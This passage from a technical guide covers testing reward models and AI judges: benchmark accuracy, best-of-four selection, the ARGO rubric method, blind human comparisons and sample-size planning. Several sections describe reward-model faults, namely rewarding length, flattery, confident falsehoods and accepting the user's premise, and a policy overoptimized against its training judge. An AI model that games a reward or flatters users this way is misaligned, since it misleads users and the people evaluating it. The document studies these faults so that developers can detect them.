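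Several of the original numbers need caution. The 46.8% may be a copying error, because another reward model has the same average and the same accuracy in seven of the eight genres. Ying and colleagues describe the four single-score reward models they tested as no better than chance. That is true of the four models' average, but one of them ranked 62.6% of the English pairs correctly, far too many to be luck.

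The most striking result was 81.8% for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that reasons before giving a verdict, but Xu and colleagues got 59.8% when they tested the same model. A general difference in method probably doesn't explain the gap, because the two papers nearly agree about a closely related model, at 56.8% and 57.4%. Xu and colleagues' own system, in which one model writes a rubric and another applies it, scored 63.2%. Newer prompted judges scored between 51% and 64% on the 263-pair sample, and giving them rubrics hardly helped. The 81.8% is therefore weak evidence that reasoning solves the problem.

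The pairs are also less well matched than their description suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Some very long texts account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. A judge that favours length could therefore score above 50% even if it can't assess quality.

Ying and colleagues emphasize how much accuracy varies by genre, and on Chinese poetry alone, single-score models range from 18.2% to 81.8%. Those percentages match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, and the other single-score models' results on that genre also fit 11 pairs. With so few pairs, a score could easily differ from the true accuracy by 30 points by chance. A developer who wants to know whether a ranker can judge poems needs a few hundred pairs of poems.

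### Finding the best of several

To select the best answer, a ranker has to score it above every other candidate. If the ranker picks the best answer in 70% of pairwise comparisons and its mistakes are independent, it will place that answer above three rivals about 34% of the time (0.7³). Real mistakes overlap, so the figure is usually higher, but a developer should measure it directly.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests rankers on 1,865 prompts, most of them from people's real conversations with chatbots. Five of its six parts cover factual accuracy, exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In these parts, the ranker has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth part uses questions with several right answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. A ranker gets credit for scoring all the right answers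 above the wrong ones, and for leaving a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. This penalizes a ranker that strongly prefers "green", a fault that also matters in subjective tasks.

To test whether the benchmark predicts success in use, the researchers had 113 reward models each choose among 16 candidates from a single policy with 8 billion parameters. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their choices. But six of the seven tasks behind that average have definite right answers. They cover mathematics, code, factual questions, checkable instructions and reasoning problems. The seventh, AlpacaEval 2, consists of general requests, and a language model judges the responses. The 113 models also ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The benchmark is therefore a good way to rule out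 poor reward models, but it provides little evidence about which of two good ones would choose better stories.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a ranker can adapt to what different users want. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. For a question about armed robbery, a short, formal answer suits a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a prompt that asks for an explanation for teenagers. The ranker has to pick the answer that each prompt was written to suit. Zhou and Li also reworded every prompt twice to see whether the ranking stayed the same.

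| Ranker | Correct in pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rate each answer | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The Skywork reward model was about as accurate as a much larger chat model and far less sensitive to wording. However, a ranking counts as inconsistent if two poor answers swap places, even if the winner stays the same. Prompted ratings probably did worse partly because they often tie, and ties count as mistakes. A smaller chat model that rated each answer scored 20.0% on best of four, which is below chance.

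Language models wrote RMGAP's prompts and answers, and people checked only a fifth of the material. The prompts state what the user wants, so RMGAP tests whether a ranker follows requests about style, which is easier than guessing an unstated taste. The best score was still only 49.3%. A developer whose users often ask for a particular style should build a similar test from those users' real prompts.

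### Controlled changes to style and length

Ordinary test pairs differ in many ways at once, so a wrong choice doesn't show what caused the error. To find the cause, a developer can use controlled pairs, which differ in only one feature. Padding a good answer with repetition, adding headings to a letter of condolence, making a guess sound certain or inserting praise for the user should not raise the score. Deleting a "not" or exchanging two people's roles should lower it, because these edits damage the content while keeping the style.

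Real failures suggest which features to test. One user asked how to simulate an external electric field when the orientation of a molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on software and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, a prompted judge scored it 9.26, while people gave it 5.87. Xu and colleagues describe a user who asked whether a thumb war is violent. One judge preferred a detailed answer about armed conflict, which never mentioned thumb wars, to one that answered the question.

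A language model that edits the answers may change more than the developer intended, so it is useful to have people check a sample of the edited pairs. They may notice an accidental change in content, or they may share the ranker's preference. A higher score for headings is a fault only where readers don't want headings.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

Controlled tests only find faults that somebody thought to look for. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe an OpenAI method called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) that searches for a written rubric matching a reward model's choices. It repeats four steps:

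1. A language model writes several candidate rubrics.
2. A separate judge model applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and the system measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes rubrics with close matches more likely.
4. The system adds feedback on what worked and what didn't to the rubric writer's prompt.

The match covers probabilities as well as winners. For a pair of answers, let p be the reward model's probability that the first is better and q the judge's probability under the rubric. The search minimizes the average of

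p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the KL divergence between the two predictions. If p is 0.77, the penalty is zero when q is also 0.77, about 0.06 when q is 0.60 and about 0.47 when q is 0.30. A rubric that makes the judge pick the wrong answer confidently therefore does much worse than one that leaves it slightly unsure.

The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models, the first based on comparisons by raters similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the second on comparisons by experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model put relevance and concrete output, such as code or lists, ahead of accuracy, and described concrete output as highly valued "even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. The rubric for the second model favoured direct answers, exact instruction-following and factual accuracy, and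 penalized menus of options, invented details and claims to have done something impossible, such as sending an email.

Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the first model could amplify flattery and confident falsehoods. But the two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so their tastes may explain only part of the difference between the rubrics.

ARGO also examined a reward model that ranks web pages with the same content but different designs. The rubric put content, layout and typography above working controls, and the reward model preferred a better-looking page with broken buttons. The raters had compared the pages' appearance, so the model had learned to judge appearance. A developer who wants attractive pages that work should test the buttons with a program and use the reward model to choose among the pages that pass.

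A learned rubric only partly describes the reward model. For the ordinary users' model, rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of pairs. Rubrics that learned from the raters' original choices reached about 64% accuracy. The researchers think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. The comparison may also have favoured the first group of rubrics, because the paper generally measures accuracy as agreement with the reward model.

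The rubric can also match the reward model's choices for the wrong reasons. A criterion about confidence, for example, may match only because confident answers contain more code, and the judge has its own biases. A developer should treat each criterion as a hypothesis and test it with controlled pairs. Sodhi and colleagues note that ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse for a mixture such as sales reports and legal documents. They also don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion and training a policy on the edited rubric would remove the behaviour.

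### Blind comparison by people

The most direct way to test a ranker is to have people compare its choices with what the policy would have produced anyway. For each prompt, the developer draws n candidates from the policy, lets the ranker choose one, and draws one fresh answer. Raters compare the two in random order, without knowing which one the ranker chose. They should not be the people whose choices trained the ranker, since it may have learned their particular habits. Raters can also compare the ranker's choices with the longest candidates. If they don't prefer the ranker's choices, selecting the longest candidate would work just as well.

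Even a useful ranker may win by only a modest margin. In the earlier example, where score and quality have a correlation of 0.5, the best-of-4 answer has higher true quality than a fresh sample 65% of the time. If each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, raters should prefer the best-of-4 answer in about 60% of comparisons (0.65 × 0.84 + 0.35 × 0.16).

Under these assumptions, more prompts are a better use of the budget than more raters per prompt. Detecting the 60% win rate takes about 190 prompts with one rater each. A majority vote of three raters raises the expected win rate to 63%, which reduces the number of prompts needed to about 115 but increases the number of judgements to about 345. Several ratings on a small share of the prompts are still useful for measuring disagreement.

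The comparison should use the same number of candidates, n, that the developer plans to use in deployment, because overoptimization may not appear with fewer. Raters should also read the winners for serious faults, which an average win rate can hide. If none of 300 winners contains a dangerous answer, the true rate of dangerous answers is probably below 1%. That is reassuring for a writing assistant but not nearly enough for medical advice.

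### A trial inside training

If the scores will also train a policy, success at best-of-n isn't enough. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning and measured the resulting policies on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Others, including some with top scores, produced much worse policies when they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from a different kind of prompt. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

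Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied the same problem in creative writing. They used LitBench, which pairs Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as better. Votes also reflect popularity and timing, so LitBench filters the pairs by posting time, length, vote margin and engagement.

The researchers trained a reference judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs. On another 1,000 pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs of stories, and trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the results. They trained some of these to give only a verdict, by imitating the reference judge's labels. They trained others to reason first, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the right verdict.

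Each of these judges then trained a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At every step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training made the preferred story more likely. The reference judge rated the policies every ten steps using Elo scores.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judges trained policies with higher peak ratings. In the eighth, which used the smallest policy, the reasoning judge was slightly ahead. The answer-only judges' average lead across all eight settings was 126 Elo points, which means the reference judge would prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 67% of the time. In five settings, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons.

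Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between versions of a judge. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

In one run, the policy was overoptimized between steps 320 and 460. Its rating by the reasoning judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the opposite directions are a clear warning, and a developer who watched only the first rating would have missed it and continued training.

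The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, which could explain the difference, so these results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse at training writers. The reference is also a learned judge. It answers without reasoning, comes from the same Qwen3 family and was trained by imitation, so its preferences may be closer to those of the answer-only judges. High ratings also did not guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy had the same opening line.

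Raychev and colleagues checked 80 pairs of stories with a different, larger Qwen judge. It preferred the answer-only policies' stories in 42 pairs (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). This check is too small to confirm or contradict the main result. No people judged the stories, and the study did not test best-of-n, so a developer who only ranks candidates has no reason yet to avoid reasoning judges. The practical lesson is to test a judge on the policy's latest stories as well as on fixed pairs by other writers.

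### A test plan

The necessary number of comparisons depends on the smallest improvement that would matter. Suppose that the true win rate is p and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting that it differs from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. This chance of detection is called power. The number of independent comparisons is then about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

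For p = 0.55, this gives (0.98 + 0.418)²/0.0025, or roughly 800 comparisons. A win rate of 60% takes about 200, 65% takes about 85, and 52% takes about 4,900. A test with 80 comparisons, like the check on the Reddit stories, would miss a true win rate of 55% almost nine times in ten.

The table applies the same arithmetic to each test. It assumes one comparison per prompt, because several comparisons on one prompt give less information than the same number on different prompts.

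| Test | Suggested size | What this size can show |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 1,000 held-out pairs | Accuracy to within about 3 points |
| Effect of answer order, for judges that compare | 300 pairs, each in both orders | The share of changed verdicts to within about 6 points |
| Best of four | 500 prompts | Accuracy to within about 4 points |
| Controlled changes | 200 pairs for each feature | A preference of 60% or more for the changed version |
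| Blind human comparison with a fresh sample | 800 prompts | A win rate of 55% or more |
| Search for serious faults | 300 winners at the planned n | If there are none, a rate probably below 1% |
| Training trial | 200 human comparisons at each of several points | A win rate of 60% or more over the starting policy |

Choosing between two good rankers takes more data. If one is 70% accurate and the other 73%, and they disagree on a fifth of the pairs, a developer needs about 1,700 pairs to tell them apart when testing both on the same pairs. Most of the information comes from pairs where they disagree, so a developer with a small budget can run both on many unlabelled pairs and pay raters to judge only the disagreements.

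The developer should decide on the sample size and the pass mark before looking at any results. Five independent tests of useless ranker settings, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 23% chance of producing at least one apparent success. The developer can guard against this by choosing the best setting on one set of prompts and confirming it on a second, unused set. Whenever the policy changes, the developer needs new candidates for the blind comparison, because the old results apply to answers that the policy may no longer produce.
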